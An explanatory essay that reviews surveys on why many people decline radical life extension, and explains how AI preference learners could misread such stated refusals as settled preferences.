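# Public resistance to life extension and what an AI should learn from it

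## The question people are asked and why it is hard for an AI to interpret

Radical life extension means slowing or reversing ageing with medicine so that people could live decades longer than they do today, usually to 120 or more. No treatment does this yet, but pollsters have asked people whether they would take one. Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) found that 56 per cent of American adults would refuse and 38 per cent would accept.

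A hypothetical survey respondent, Ruth, is 58. The interviewer tells her that Americans live to about 80 on average, and that some people think new treatments will slow ageing and let the average person reach at least 120. He asks how much she has heard about this, whether it would be good or bad for society, and whether she would want the treatments herself. She says no. An AI system then has to use her answer, and thousands like it, to help a health ministry divide its research budget. Perhaps Ruth has weighed a much longer life and does not want it. Perhaps she pictured forty years in a nursing home, was still thinking about the question on society, or had never considered the matter and gave the reply that sounded modest. The AI should use her answer differently depending on the reason for it, but it sees the same "no" in every case.

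### What the treatments would and would not do

Healthspan is the part of a person's life spent free of serious disease and decline, while lifespan is the total length of that life. *Translating Geroscience Into Clinical Practice* (Pinnelli, Babu and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that healthspan is eight to ten years shorter than lifespan. If a treatment only closed this gap, people would die at about the age they do now, but in better health. In a survey of 1,000 American adults described in *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026), 64 per cent would accept a shorter life if it guaranteed them freedom from physical and mental decline. Yet 61 per cent of the same sample would pause their biological age at a chosen year if they could, and someone whose body stayed at 40 would probably live well past 120.

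It may be hard to have better health without a longer life. A drug that slowed ageing would reduce illness at any given age and also lengthen life, perhaps eventually by a great deal. *Tragedy and delight*, an essay on the ethics of slowed ageing, presents this as a dilemma, because many people who would welcome the relief from illness find the thought of living to 150 unnerving.

Curing a single disease is a much smaller step. The rise in life expectancy has slowed in many places, and *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* names advances against cancer and dementia as one thing that might revive it. But a woman who survives cancer at 80 still faces heart disease, frailty and other conditions. Ageing is the strongest risk factor for these, as Marzetti and Picca (2026) point out in *Biological aging for the advancement of biogerontology*. Researchers in their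 field, geroscience, study whether treating the biology of ageing itself would delay many diseases at once. The public mostly does not see ageing this way, and only 9 per cent of the people in McKeever's survey called it a medical condition that science should actively try to treat.

Living to 120 is also far from living forever, so a respondent who hears "120" and thinks of eternity is answering a different question from the one asked. Steele (2026) notes in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)* that even if doctors could cure every disease, a bus or an asteroid would eventually kill everybody. *Should we treat aging as a disease?* quotes the term "medical immortality" for the strongest case short of true immortality, in which neither age nor disease can kill a person but an accident or a murderer still can. With a constant one-in-a-thousand risk of death each year, such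 a person would live a thousand years on average.

At the end of 2026 medicine can offer none of this. Leslie (2026), in *U.S. agency will devote $144 million to studies that slow aging*, wrote in March that no treatment for ageing had ever passed rigorous testing and won approval. Pinnelli and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence up to August, found no definitive evidence that any candidate treatment lengthens life in healthy humans. The candidates include metformin, rapamycin and senolytics, which are drugs that kill the senescent, or worn-out, cells that build up with age. Human trials are under way, but their aims are narrow. In one of them, *REPROGRAM*, the protocol is for 60 adults aged 70 and over to take metformin, fisetin or spermidine for three weeks, after which researchers will look for senescent cells in their fat tissue. In June the Boston company Life Biosciences announced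 that it had treated the first person with partial reprogramming, a gene therapy that switches on three genes to make old cells more like young ones. The trial is for glaucoma, an eye disease, and the company's chief scientific officer told Ledford (2026), in *World-first*, that it was not attempting whole-body rejuvenation for now. By October three people had received the therapy; it appeared safe, and two of them showed early signs of better vision, according to Park (2026), in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*. The American health research agency ARPA-H is paying seven teams for work that will include what it calls the first clinical trials aimed at extending healthspan. Pinnelli and colleagues say outright that the near-term goal is more healthy years and that radical life extension is not in prospect.

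### Four senses of "what she wants"

People who say that an AI should give Ruth what she wants may mean any of four things. The example of her afternoon drink shows how they differ.

Ruth tells her husband that she wants to eat less sugar. This is her stated preference, which is what a person says they want when asked. Most afternoons she buys a fruit smoothie at the café instead of tea, so the smoothie is her revealed preference, which is what her choices suggest she wants. She believes the smoothie contains hardly any sugar, but it contains as much as a can of cola. If the waiter told her, she would switch to tea. Tea is therefore her informed preference, which is what a person would want if someone corrected their relevant factual mistakes, even though she orders it only about one day in four.

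Her idealized preference is what she would want after full information, clear thinking and whatever other improvements a theory specifies. This is harder to pin down because the result depends on which improvements the theory allows, and somebody has to choose them. Given a quiet hour to think, Ruth might realize that her worry about sugar began with a magazine article she no longer believes and that drinking the smoothie is the best ten minutes of her day, so she might go back to it. Or she might think about her father's diabetes and give it up for good. The best-known proposal of this kind for AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), from 2004. Under CEV, an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, where those wishes agree.

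An AI can directly observe only Ruth's stated preference about radical life extension. Nobody can buy the treatment, so her choices show at most how she approaches lesser measures, such as exercise or existing medicine. Her informed and idealized preferences are the answers she would give under conditions she has never been in.

### How AI systems learn from ratings and comparisons

A preference learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their answers, comparisons or behaviour. The most familiar method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which lets developers train chatbots without having to write down what makes a reply good. People read two replies to the same request and choose the better one. Engineers use many of these choices to train a second program, the reward model, to give higher scores to the replies that people chose. They then train the chatbot to produce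 replies that score highly.

To get from choices to scores, engineers need an assumption about how choosing relates to wanting. The most common one, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe and criticise, is that people are noisily rational: they tend to pick what is better by their own lights, with some random slips. In symbols, the probability that a person makes choice *c* is

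$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here *U* is the utility to the chooser of the outcome, E denotes expected value, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows large she almost always picks the best option. With two options, the odds of her choosing one over the other equal *e* raised to the power of β times the difference in their expected utilities. If Ruth buys the smoothie rather than the tea on three days out of four, the odds are three to one. With β set at 1, the learner infers that the smoothie is worth ln 3, or about 1.1, units more to her than the tea.

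That number predicts Ruth's orders well, but it implies the opposite of what she would prefer if she were informed. The model allows for random mistakes, but Ruth makes the same mistake about the sugar every day. Unless the designers also model her beliefs, a consistent mistake can't be distinguished from a preference. Researchers apply the same formula to stated comparisons, so a learner can use survey answers as it uses purchases, but it can misread them in the same way.

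Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to treating preferences as basic facts about a person. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, often when a choice comes up. A score records that Ruth ranks one thing above another but not why, so a learner has little basis for predicting what she will prefer when she meets a new option. They favour models that assume people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Such a model would give more weight to decisions that followed longer deliberation, and would tie a person's preferences to how she would act if she were "more thoughtful, reflective, and informed". Work with this aim can be called reflective preference learning, meaning methods by which an AI tries to learn the preferences people would hold on reflection, and not only those they first express. By that standard, a reply to a telephone interviewer on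 a subject the interviewer has just introduced should count for something, but not very much.

### Why this refusal is a hard case

Ruth can try the tea tomorrow, but she cannot try being 115 in the body of a 60-year-old woman, or ask anyone who has. The only person with a well-documented lifespan above 120 years, the Frenchwoman Jeanne Calment, reached that age through ordinary aging. Someone who rates chatbot replies can read both replies on the screen, whereas Ruth had to compare a familiar kind of life with one described to her in a sentence.

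Most respondents had also given the subject little or no thought. In the Pew survey, 54 per cent had heard nothing about the possibility before the call, and only 7 per cent had heard a lot. Pew's researchers deliberately kept the question vague about how the treatments would work, which was reasonable because nobody knows, but respondents then had to make their own assumptions about the cost, the side effects and how healthy they would be at 110. If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right that people build preferences when they need them, some respondents may have decided to refuse only when the interviewer asked.

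A wrong guess would be harmful either way. If the refusal rests on an error and an AI takes it at face value, the AI may help steer money and talent away from treatments that people would have been glad of, each of whom would lose decades of life. If the refusal is considered and the AI explains it away, the AI would be overruling adults about their own lives because of a theory about what they really want. Ruth could hardly argue back, since the AI would already be discounting what she says.

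Engineers can usually test a preference learner on cases where everyone agrees about the right answer, but informed people disagree about life extension. The bioethicist Leon Kass, whom *Should we treat aging as a disease?* quotes, urged his readers to "resist the siren song of the conquest of aging and death". The physician Ezekiel Emanuel wrote in 2014 that he hoped to die at 75, because decline after that age makes the remaining years a burden on the person and on those who love them. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, an essay in favour of extending lifespan, answers him by citing a decade of discoveries in the biology of ageing. Informed people also disagree about how much medicine could extend life. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) recounts a radio debate in which the biologist David Sinclair called Kass's fears a false alarm, arguing that medicine could add only about 30 per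 cent to human lifespan, turning 80 years into 104. Kass replied that modest successes in science tend to lead to much larger ones. De Grey, himself a prominent advocate of defeating ageing, thought Kass had the stronger argument.

### Four readings of a "no"

Ruth may be refusing because she mistakenly assumes that she would spend the extra decades frail. A treatment that slowed ageing would postpone frailty as well. If so, her stated preference differs from her informed one, and better information would change her answer.

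Ruth's view may be a rationalisation. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when someone reaches a conclusion because it is comfortable and finds the reasons afterwards. Death at 85 or so looks certain to Ruth, and accepting a certainty is easier than resenting it. She may have accepted death first and thought of boredom or the natural order later, in which case rebutting those reasons one by one might not change her mind.

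A third possibility is that Ruth refuses out of concern for others. She might enjoy the extra years but expect life extension to crowd the planet or to be available only to the rich. Her objection would then rest partly on a forecast, which could be wrong, and partly on a moral view about what she may take for herself.

Or the refusal may express a final value, something a person wants for its own sake. Ruth may believe that a good life has roughly the length and stages that human lives have had, and that it ends. Scientific findings would not bear on that belief, and an AI could reach the same answer whichever kind of preference it consulted. She may also hold several of these views at once, without being able to say how much each contributes to her answer. Pew's interviewers could record her reply only as "yes", "no", or "don't know or refused".

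## Population surveys of who would refuse a much longer life

Ruth's call follows the script that Pew Research Center used in March and April 2013 with 2,012 adults across all 50 American states. Because they were asking about something that did not exist, the researchers began with more than 500 short pilot interviews, in which people said in their own words what a much longer life brought to mind. They based several of the final questions on those replies. For the main survey, interviewers called random landline and mobile numbers and spoke English or Spanish. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, far too small to explain why refusals outnumbered acceptances by 18 points.

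### What Pew asked and what people said

Early in the call, before any mention of living to 120, the interviewers asked, "If you had your choice, how long would you like to live?" The median answer was 90, about 11 years more than American life expectancy at the time. Some 69 per cent named an age between 79 and 100, 14 per cent named 78 or less, and 9 per cent named an age above 100. The mean was 103, which suggests that a few people named very high ages.

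Later the interviewers described the treatments that might let people reach 120. They first asked whether these would be "a good thing or a bad thing for society", and 51 per cent said bad while 41 per cent said good. They then asked respondents whether they personally would want the treatments, and 56 per cent said no, 38 per cent said yes and 6 per cent gave no answer. Finally, they asked whether most people would want the treatments, and 68 per cent said they would.

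The personal and social answers were closely related. Of those who thought the treatments would be good for society, 71 per cent wanted them, and of those who thought they would be bad for society, 83 per cent did not. The social question came first, so some respondents may have based their personal answer on their social one.

Opinion also varied with previous knowledge. Among the 54 per cent who had heard nothing about radical life extension before the call, 38 per cent thought it good for society and 56 per cent bad. Among the rest, 46 per cent thought it good and 47 per cent bad. On the personal question, 32 per cent of those who had heard nothing would accept and 62 per cent would refuse. Those who had heard at least a little were more evenly divided, but slightly more would still refuse (49 per cent) than accept (45 per cent). Information may turn people in favour, but people who like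 an idea are also more likely to read about it, and a single survey can't separate the two effects.

### Australia, Germany, Singapore and Russia

A few years before Pew, Brad Partridge and colleagues at the University of Queensland interviewed 605 Australians aged 18 to 96 about a pill that would raise the maximum human lifespan. The pill would work by delaying ageing, not by curing diseases (University of Queensland, 2009). In the team's 2011 analysis, about 35 per cent of the sample said they would take it, close to Pew's 38 per cent. Australians had heard as little about the subject as Americans, according to figures in *The American Public Increasingly Desires Life Extension*, an article by Milova, a campaigner for longevity research: 54 per cent knew nothing of it and 5 per cent knew quite a lot.

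Partridge's team also asked whether respondents supported the research itself, and about 65 per cent did. Many Australians were therefore content for scientists to develop a pill they would not take themselves. The health ministry wants to use Ruth's answer to help divide its budget, but her "no" concerns her own use. An AI that counted it as a vote against funding would be guessing at her view of the research.

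Most work outside the English-speaking countries has asked people what age they would ideally reach, without mentioning a treatment. Frieder Lang and Fiona Rupprecht reviewed this work in a 2019 article, reprinted in Rupprecht's dissertation, *Ideal Life Expectancy* (2023). They found that answers usually fall into four patterns. Most people want a longer life as long as they stay healthy. Some want to go on "as long as it goes", or for a few more years, and would often rather not think about it. Some, more often the young, want a very long or endless life. Others, more often the very old, want no more time than they expect to get. Lang and Rupprecht put the share of people who wish to live forever or to overcome ageing at 3 to 10 per cent, based on two earlier studies.

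The ages people want to reach are modest almost everywhere. *To Live or Die* summarises a study of 715 university students in Austria, Norway, Poland and Russia, in which 53 per cent wanted to reach their eighties or nineties, 26 per cent wanted 100 years or more and 21 per cent wanted fewer than 80. *Aging-related fears and their associations with ideal life expectancy* (Rupprecht, Martin and Lang, 2021) found an average ideal of 87.6 years in a German online sample from 2020. *Americans want to live to 88, but fear cash runs out* (Lee, 2026) reports almost the same figure from an American retirement survey.

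Lang and Rupprecht also compared 994 Germans and 175 Americans with 281 Taiwanese and 228 people from Hong Kong, and the Western respondents tended to want longer lives. Samples of that size and kind cannot represent whole countries, but a much better survey from Singapore fits this pattern. For *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications*, Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent students to 9,781 addresses in the summer of 2024 and analysed answers from 2,003 adults. They asked a guaranteed-health question, which states that body and mind would stay healthy. *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (Donner, Fortney and colleagues, 2016) found that this condition makes Americans want far longer lives. In Singapore, about 65 per cent still chose a lifespan between 60 and 90 years, and only about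 8 per cent wanted to live past 120. The bands were 30 years wide, so someone who wanted to live to 62 gave the same answer as someone who wanted to live to 89.

In July 2026 the Russian polling organisation ФОМ interviewed 1,500 adults at home for *Увеличение продолжительности жизни* (*Increasing Life Expectancy*). It asked what advantages humanity would gain if average lifespans rose to, say, 120 or 150 years, and offered no answers to choose from. Some 68 per cent either saw no advantages or gave no answer. The published figure combines these two groups, so it doesn't show how many people had considered the matter and seen no benefit, and how many simply had no opinion. Respondents said little more about the drawbacks. Only 13 per cent mentioned overpopulation, the most common answer. The result looks more like a lack of opinions than hostility.

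### The National Geographic survey of August 2026

The most detailed recent American figures come from a survey that *National Geographic* commissioned from the firm FINN Partners and that McKeever reported. Its 1,000 respondents matched the adult population by age, gender and region. None of the published questions matches Pew's question about what respondents would want for themselves, so the survey gives no refusal rate to compare with Pew's 56 per cent, but it gives more detail about what people would accept and what they would pay for it.

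A little over half of respondents would try at least one new longevity treatment if it did well in early human trials. If the FDA approved the treatments, 42 per cent would take a daily pill that reprogrammed their cells, 27 per cent would take drugs against senescent cells, 22 per cent would have their blood plasma diluted and 18 per cent would have their aged organs replaced. Fewer people accept the more drastic procedures, which suggests that some of the resistance is to the treatments rather than to the extra years. Respondents also worried about risk. 72 per cent were concerned about the dangers of the new technologies, and when told of possible harms such as cancer, 48 per cent wanted trials to go ahead only with extreme caution.

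FINN Partners also asked what people would give up for ten more healthy years from a safe, approved treatment. A third said they would give up alcohol, 16 per cent would retire later, 15 per cent would give up their favourite food and 9 per cent would leave their relationship. Nearly a fifth would give up nothing. Nobody had to act on these answers, but they don't suggest that the public is desperate for more time.

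The 64 per cent who preferred a shorter life free of decline were choosing it over a longer life with frailty. The Korea Daily's *Healthy Lifespan* (2026) reports a similar result from another survey, in which 72 per cent would take fewer years in good health over many in bad. Neither figure counts people who would turn down a long life in good health, because neither question offered one. An AI that recorded "64 per cent prefer shorter lives" would leave out that the longer life on offer came with frailty.

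Forty-one per cent thought that lives beyond 150 would be very or somewhat beneficial to society, mainly because older generations would pass on more wisdom and contribute for longer. A quarter disagreed. Respondents were also asked what society should give up so that people could live past 120. Twenty per cent would accept higher taxes, another 20 per cent stricter limits on having children, and 13 per cent smaller pensions. A quarter said no such trade would be acceptable.

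### Who resists more

Views on radical life extension are similar across most of the groups one might expect to disagree. The table shows the share of each group that told Pew Research Center they would want the treatments.

| Groups compared | Would want treatment (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Think it good for society / bad for society | 71 / 13 | 58 |
| Think life-prolonging medical advances good / bad | 49 / about 20 | about 29 |
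| Had heard at least a little / nothing | 45 / 32 | 13 |
| Black or Hispanic / white | 46 / 34 | 12 |
| Men / women | 43 / 34 | 9 |
| Aged 18–49 / 50 and over | 42 / 34 | 8 |
| Do not believe in God / believe | 44 / 38 | 6 |
| Democratic / Republican | 40 / 36 | 4 |
| High school or less / college degree | 41 / 37 | 4 |

Education made no statistically significant difference, and neither did political party among white respondents. Religion was nearly as weak a predictor. Of people who went to services occasionally, 45 per cent would want the treatments, compared with 33 per cent of those who went every week and 36 per cent of those who hardly ever went. Attendance mattered more among white evangelical Protestants and white Catholics, whose regular attenders were less likely to want the treatments. Among the evangelicals, 22 per cent of those who went at least weekly would want them, compared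 with 40 per cent of those who went less often.

Women resist life extension more than men do in nearly every survey. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, slightly under half of the men in Australia would take the pill, but only about a quarter of the women would, a wider gap than Pew's. They also found that women in Singapore wanted shorter lives than men did. In a 2018 YouGov poll of Americans, 23 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women wanted to live forever. In Pew's survey, however, men and women gave roughly the same median ideal age and were about equally likely to call life extension good for society. The American difference may therefore concern the treatment more than the length of life, though nobody has tested this directly.

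The effect of age is harder to interpret. Older people accept a longer life less often, but they do not necessarily refuse it more often. In Pew's sample, 57 per cent of those under 30 and 59 per cent of those over 65 refused, and more of the older group could not say. Younger people gave a lower ideal age, with a median of 85 for those under 30, perhaps because 85 seems older to a 25-year-old than to a 75-year-old. But the young are the keenest when pollsters ask about living forever. The Faraday Institute's *Science & Religion* (2022) describes a YouGov poll in which 9 per cent of Britons wanted to live past 200 and a further 17 per cent wanted to live forever, with those over 65 the least interested. In Singapore, age had no clear effect.

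Black Americans stood out in Pew's survey for wanting long lives, with a median ideal age of 94, although their life expectancy was about four years below that of white Americans. They were also more hopeful, with 78 per cent expecting their lives to be better in ten years, against 48 per cent of white respondents. Across the whole sample, optimistic people were modestly more likely to accept life extension, but Pew's researchers did not claim to have explained the racial difference. In Singapore, by contrast, Malay and Indian respondents wanted shorter lives than the Chinese majority.

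Few surveys measure interest in science. Donner's team did, and according to *Bridging expectations and science*, respondents with that interest shifted further than others towards wanting to live beyond 120 when good health was certain. Committed supporters of life extension are a separate population. In *The Mental Landscape of Imagining Life Beyond the Current Life Span*, they gave life extension an average score of 99 for being ethical, while students gave it 40. An AI that learned about life extension from online longevity forums would be learning from these supporters.

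These differences leave most of the disagreement unexplained. Sex, age, education, ethnicity and life goals together accounted for only 4 per cent of the variation in how long Singaporeans wanted to live. In the German sample, age, sex, education, health and satisfaction with life accounted for under 5 per cent. An AI could therefore predict Ruth's answer better from what she thinks of medicine than from the fact that she is a white woman of 58. Well before they described the treatments, Pew's interviewers asked whether advances that prolong life are good or "interfere with the natural cycle of life", and the replies predicted the later answer better than any demographic fact.

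### What people want and what they think others want

Only 38 per cent of Pew's respondents would take the treatments, but 68 per cent thought that most people would. If the personal answers are true, a large majority were wrong about what most people would choose. At least 24 per cent of the sample, more than two in five of those who refused, said no for themselves while expecting most people to say yes. The 30-point gap between the first two figures does not measure how far people misjudge each other, because someone who believes that 55 per cent of Americans would accept should give the same answer, "yes, most", as someone who believes that 95 per cent would.

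One explanation is modesty. Asking for forty extra years may feel greedy, especially when speaking to a stranger, whereas saying that other people would want them does not. If so, the answer about others is a better guide to what respondents privately want, and true acceptance is well above 38 per cent. The Singapore survey offers a little evidence against this, because people there filled in the questionnaire themselves, on a screen or on paper, and still mostly chose an ordinary lifespan. But a student had come to their door, and Singaporeans may differ from Americans on this question.

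Alternatively, people may be honest about themselves and mistaken about everyone else. Films and advertisements often show characters who long to stay young, while a neighbour who is content to die at 88 seldom mentions it. In that case, the 38 per cent figure is accurate. Or respondents may have imagined their own old age in more detail than other people's. When Ruth thinks of herself at 115, she thinks of her knees, her savings and her husband's funeral. She has no such details in mind for "most people", so she can easily suppose that they would like more time.

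Pew's figures fit all these accounts. Researchers could distinguish between them by having some people answer in private, by asking about others first, and by asking for an estimated percentage instead of a yes or no. Until someone does, an AI should not infer what the public wants from what respondents think "most people" want. Doing so in 2013 would have suggested that a majority wanted the treatments, when a majority said they did not.

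### How far the answers can be trusted

Surveys like Pew's show that many people in several countries decline a much longer life when asked without preparation, but not that they had a view before the call. Of the people in Pew's sample who had heard nothing about the subject, 94 per cent still gave a definite answer to the personal question within minutes. Some respondents also gave answers that did not fit together. At most 9 per cent had named an ideal age above 100 and another 9 per cent had named none, so at least a fifth of the sample must have chosen 100 or less and then accepted a treatment to reach 120. They may have had ordinary ageing in mind the first time and slowed ageing the second, but their wish still depended heavily on what the interviewer had just described.

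However, Rupprecht concluded that a person's ideal lifespan is stable and can be measured reliably. It barely changed in her German data during the coronavirus pandemic, even though fear of death peaked at the start. *How Long Would You Like to Live?* cites an earlier study in which people who wanted shorter lives were more likely to die during the follow-up. Random answers would not predict deaths, although this may be partly because ill people both want less time and have less. But these studies asked about ideal ages, which people can judge from the lives of their parents and grandparents. They do not show that views on living to 120 through medical treatment would be as stable. Most likely, respondents did make up their answers during the call, but based them on attitudes to medicine, nature and old age that they had held for years. A preference learner could trust those attitudes more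 than the "yes" or "no" that respondents gave.

Loosely held answers also make it hard to tell whether opinion has changed. Pew in 2013 and FINN Partners in 2026 both found 41 per cent in favour on the question about society, but this doesn't show that opinion stayed the same, because the questions differed. Pew asked about 120 years and FINN Partners about 150. Pew's respondents had to judge whether the change would be good or bad overall, while those in 2026 judged whether society would reap any benefits, which is easier to grant. Opposition fell from 51 per cent to a quarter, but the drop may be due entirely to the wording. Milova compared Pew's 38 per cent with a 2018 YouGov poll in which 61 per cent of Americans wanted to live either forever or "longer than normal", which could mean to 90. She took the difference as a sign that campaigning had begun to work, although she had conceded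 a few lines earlier that the questions were too different to compare.

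## Experiments that guarantee good health in the question

Pew's interviewers told Ruth that new treatments would slow ageing, but not how healthy she would be at 110. If she imagined decades of frailty, she was refusing something that a treatment for ageing ought to prevent. Donner and colleagues argue that people have negative attitudes to longer lives because they mistakenly expect this frailty. If they are right, most people should stop refusing once they are told that they would stay healthy.

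Ruth has watched relatives decline, so she could easily make the mistake of assuming that a longer life means a longer decline. Donner's team cite a study in which supercentenarians, people who live to 110 or more, had age-related diseases for only about the last 5 per cent of their lives, against about 18 per cent for the comparison group. For someone who dies at 110, 5 per cent is five and a half years. Supercentenarians are so rare that their health is weak evidence of what a drug could do for everyone else, but a very long life evidently doesn't have to include a very long illness.

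### What happened when Donner's team promised health

The team began with a survey that the *New York Times* had reported in 2012, in which 60 per cent of respondents chose the shortest lifespan on offer, 80 years, and fewer than 1 per cent chose an unlimited one. They asked 1,000 members of an American online panel a similar question. Respondents could choose to live to 85, to 120, to 150 or indefinitely. They answered for three situations, in which only their mind, only their body, or both would stay young.

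When only the mind or only the body stayed young, 65.3 per cent chose to live to 85. When both stayed young, 797 of the 1,000 respondents chose 120 or more. Of those 797, 53.1 per cent wanted to live indefinitely, which is about 42 per cent of the whole sample. The 2025 review *Bridging expectations and science* wrongly gives the 53.1 per cent as a share of all respondents. It also describes the answers about only a young mind or only a young body as "without health guarantees".

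The second slip matters more. A question that pairs a young mind with an ageing body describes a frail old age, and Pew's question did not. The share choosing 120 or more was 45 points higher with the full promise than with the partial one, but this shows only that people dislike the prospect of decades with a failing body or mind. The hypothesis is about what people assume when a question doesn't mention their health.

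The team's second survey, of 1,500 people through Google Surveys, comes closer to testing that. With health guaranteed, 74.4 per cent wished to live to 120 or longer, compared with 57.4 per cent without the guarantee. The guarantee therefore raised the share by 17 percentage points, not 45. The share who did not want to reach 120 fell by two-fifths, from 42.6 to 25.6 per cent.

In the first survey, 458 of the 653 people who had chosen 85 switched to 120 or more when the question guaranteed that both mind and body would stay young, and the other 195 still chose 85. Among those with some interest in science, 72 per cent switched, compared with 42 per cent of those with none, though only 31 people had none.

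### Surveys where people still chose ordinary lifespans

Rosenthal and colleagues modelled the question in their Singapore study on Donner's, asking people to suppose they could keep their best physical and mental health forever. Even then, most chose between 60 and 90 years, and only about 8 per cent chose more than 120.

Rosenthal's team contrast this 8 per cent with the nearly 80 per cent in Donner's survey, but the comparison overstates the difference. Donner's figure includes everyone who chose 120 years, whereas a Singaporean who wanted exactly 120 had to choose the band from 90 to 120. The published average implies that around a fifth of the sample chose that band. Even if all of them had wanted 120, only about three in ten Singaporeans would have wanted 120 years or more, which is still far below the American figure.

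The Singapore team also asked whether people would take existing medicines, such as diabetes drugs, to "optimize health", and about a third were willing. People who wanted longer lives were no more willing than anyone else. An increase of one standard deviation in desired lifespan went with a change of −0.009 standard deviations in willingness, which is indistinguishable from zero. The strongest predictor was the belief that the drugs would improve one's health (0.533 on the same scale). The researchers deliberately didn't tell respondents that the drugs might lengthen life, so people who wanted longer lives had no reason to think the drugs would help. The result therefore doesn't show that the wish for a long life has no bearing on demand for these medicines.

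In March 2025, Public Policy Polling asked 755 registered American voters how long they would want to live if they and their loved ones stayed in good health (*National Survey Results*, 2025). Forty-four per cent chose 90 years or less, 29 per cent chose 90 to 100, and only 17 per cent chose more than 100.

For *How much is enough in a perfect world?* (2018), Hornsey, Bain and colleagues first surveyed 2,392 people in nine countries and regions. They asked how long respondents would choose to live if they aged normally, and how long if they could take "a magic pill of eternal youth". Respondents could answer each question with any age or "forever". The pill raised the median ideal age only from 90 to 120, and 29.3 per cent wrote "forever". Most respondents therefore set an upper limit on their lives even when they could stay young and had no preset answers to choose from. Still, at least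 half of all respondents, counting those who wrote "forever", wanted 120 years or more.

In Canada, by contrast, a majority wanted to live to 120 even though they were not explicitly promised good health. Dragojlovic surveyed 1,231 adults online about stem cells and regenerative medicine, which aims to repair or replace damaged tissue. According to the abstract, which appears in Fight Aging!'s *Support for Radical Life Extension in Canadian Public Survey* (2013), 59 per cent wanted to live to 120 if science made it possible. Respondents may have assumed that they would be healthy, because they had already answered a series of questions about repairing the body.

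### Why the results disagree

The table lists surveys that promised lasting health or youth.

| Survey | Possible answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Donner and colleagues, United States | 85, 120, 150, indefinitely | 80% chose 120 or more |
| Public Policy Polling, United States | Under 80, 80–90, 90–100, over 100 | 17% chose over 100 |
| Hornsey and colleagues, United States | Any number, or "forever" | Median of 150 in one study, 250 in another |
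| Rosenthal and colleagues, Singapore | Five bands, from up to 60 to over 150 | 8% chose over 120 |
| Hornsey and colleagues, Singapore | Any number, or "forever" | Median of 100 |

The first two rows are the hardest to reconcile, since both describe Americans who expected to stay healthy. Much of the difference probably comes from the answer options. Donner's survey offered nothing between 85 and 120, so a woman who wanted 95 healthy years had to choose ten fewer or 25 more. Of Public Policy Polling's voters, 29 per cent wanted between 90 and 100 years, and many of them would presumably have chosen 120 from Donner's list. Respondents may also treat the options as a guide to what is normal. Three of Donner's four options were 120 or above, while three of the pollster's four age bands stopped at 100 or below. Psychologists use the term anchoring for the way people's answers drift towards numbers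 they have just seen.

The exact boundaries of the answer options matter too. Pew Research Center (2025) asked 8,750 American adults until what age they would want to live, without promising health, and let them type any number up to 200. Of these, 29 per cent wanted to reach at least 100. This figure isn't comparable with the 17 per cent of voters who chose "over 100" when promised health, because plenty of people who want a long life say "100", and the voter poll counted them in the band below. The difference therefore doesn't show that the promise of health makes people want shorter lives.

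Two YouGov polls in Britain show the effect of the question's format. In both, YouGov told respondents that ageing would stop and that they would keep their mental powers. In 2018 it offered a choice of ages, and 17 per cent of Britons chose to live forever. In the survey behind *Will it be possible to live forever?*, it asked for a yes or no, and 41 per cent said they would like to live forever, while 42 per cent said they would not. Someone who would be happiest with 200 years can choose that from a list, but may well say yes if the only alternative to "forever" is "no".

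A third British survey, Theos/Faraday's *Scientific Immortality* (2022), did not guarantee good health in its question. It found that 19 per cent of 5,153 people would like to live forever if scientists could engineer it, while 60 per cent rejected the idea. Guaranteed health seems to double the appeal of living forever if the 19 per cent is compared with the 41 per cent, but to make no difference if it is compared with the 17 per cent.

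Donner's first survey may also have encouraged people to change their answers. The same respondents answered for all three situations, and someone who sees a life with a failing mind next to a life in perfect health can tell which difference the researchers care about and may feel that writing "85" both times is the wrong response. Hornsey's respondents also answered both with and without the pill. Public Policy Polling and the Singapore team each asked about length of life only once, and both found that people wished for modest lifespans. A better experiment would give each person one version of the question, chosen at random, and compare the groups.

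The samples differ as well. Nearly all the people who chose 85 in Donner's panel had some interest in science, and online panels consist of people who sign up to answer surveys. The Singapore students knocked on doors and asked for the household member with the next birthday. In Canada, Dragojlovic found strong support in the same year that CARP, an association for older Canadians, polled its own members. CARP's *Radical Life Extension Poll Report* (2013) found that these members were more sceptical than Americans about the benefits of radical life extension, even though they had heard more about it. Neither result can be taken to represent Canadians in general without carefully checking who answered.

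Some respondents may not believe the promise. In *The Mental Landscape of Imagining Life Beyond the Current Life Span*, students and online workers rated the likelihood of life extension at about 40 to 45 out of 100, while committed supporters put it at about 90. Dragojlovic found that perceived plausibility was among the strongest predictors of support. People can answer a "suppose" question about something they think will never happen, so doubt about the science need not distort their replies. But Ruth might accept the promise and still picture her mother at 90. Researchers could check for this by asking people how healthy they had imagined themselves. Donner's, Hornsey's and Rosenthal's teams do not report doing so. If many respondents kept imagining frailty, these surveys underestimate how much of the refusal depends on it.

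Culture explains part of the gap between Singapore and the United States, because the gap remains when researchers ask both populations the same question. In the second study by Hornsey and colleagues, which covered 27 countries and regions, the pill raised the median ideal age from 80 to 100 in Singapore and from 95 to 250 in the United States. The team had predicted lower ideals in what they call holistic cultures, which are those strongly influenced by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. These traditions tend to treat good and bad experiences as inseparable, so wanting the maximum of anything can seem immature. In both studies, the median rose from 85 to 100 in holistic cultures and from 90 to 150 elsewhere. People in holistic cultures also chose lower levels of happiness, freedom and even health.

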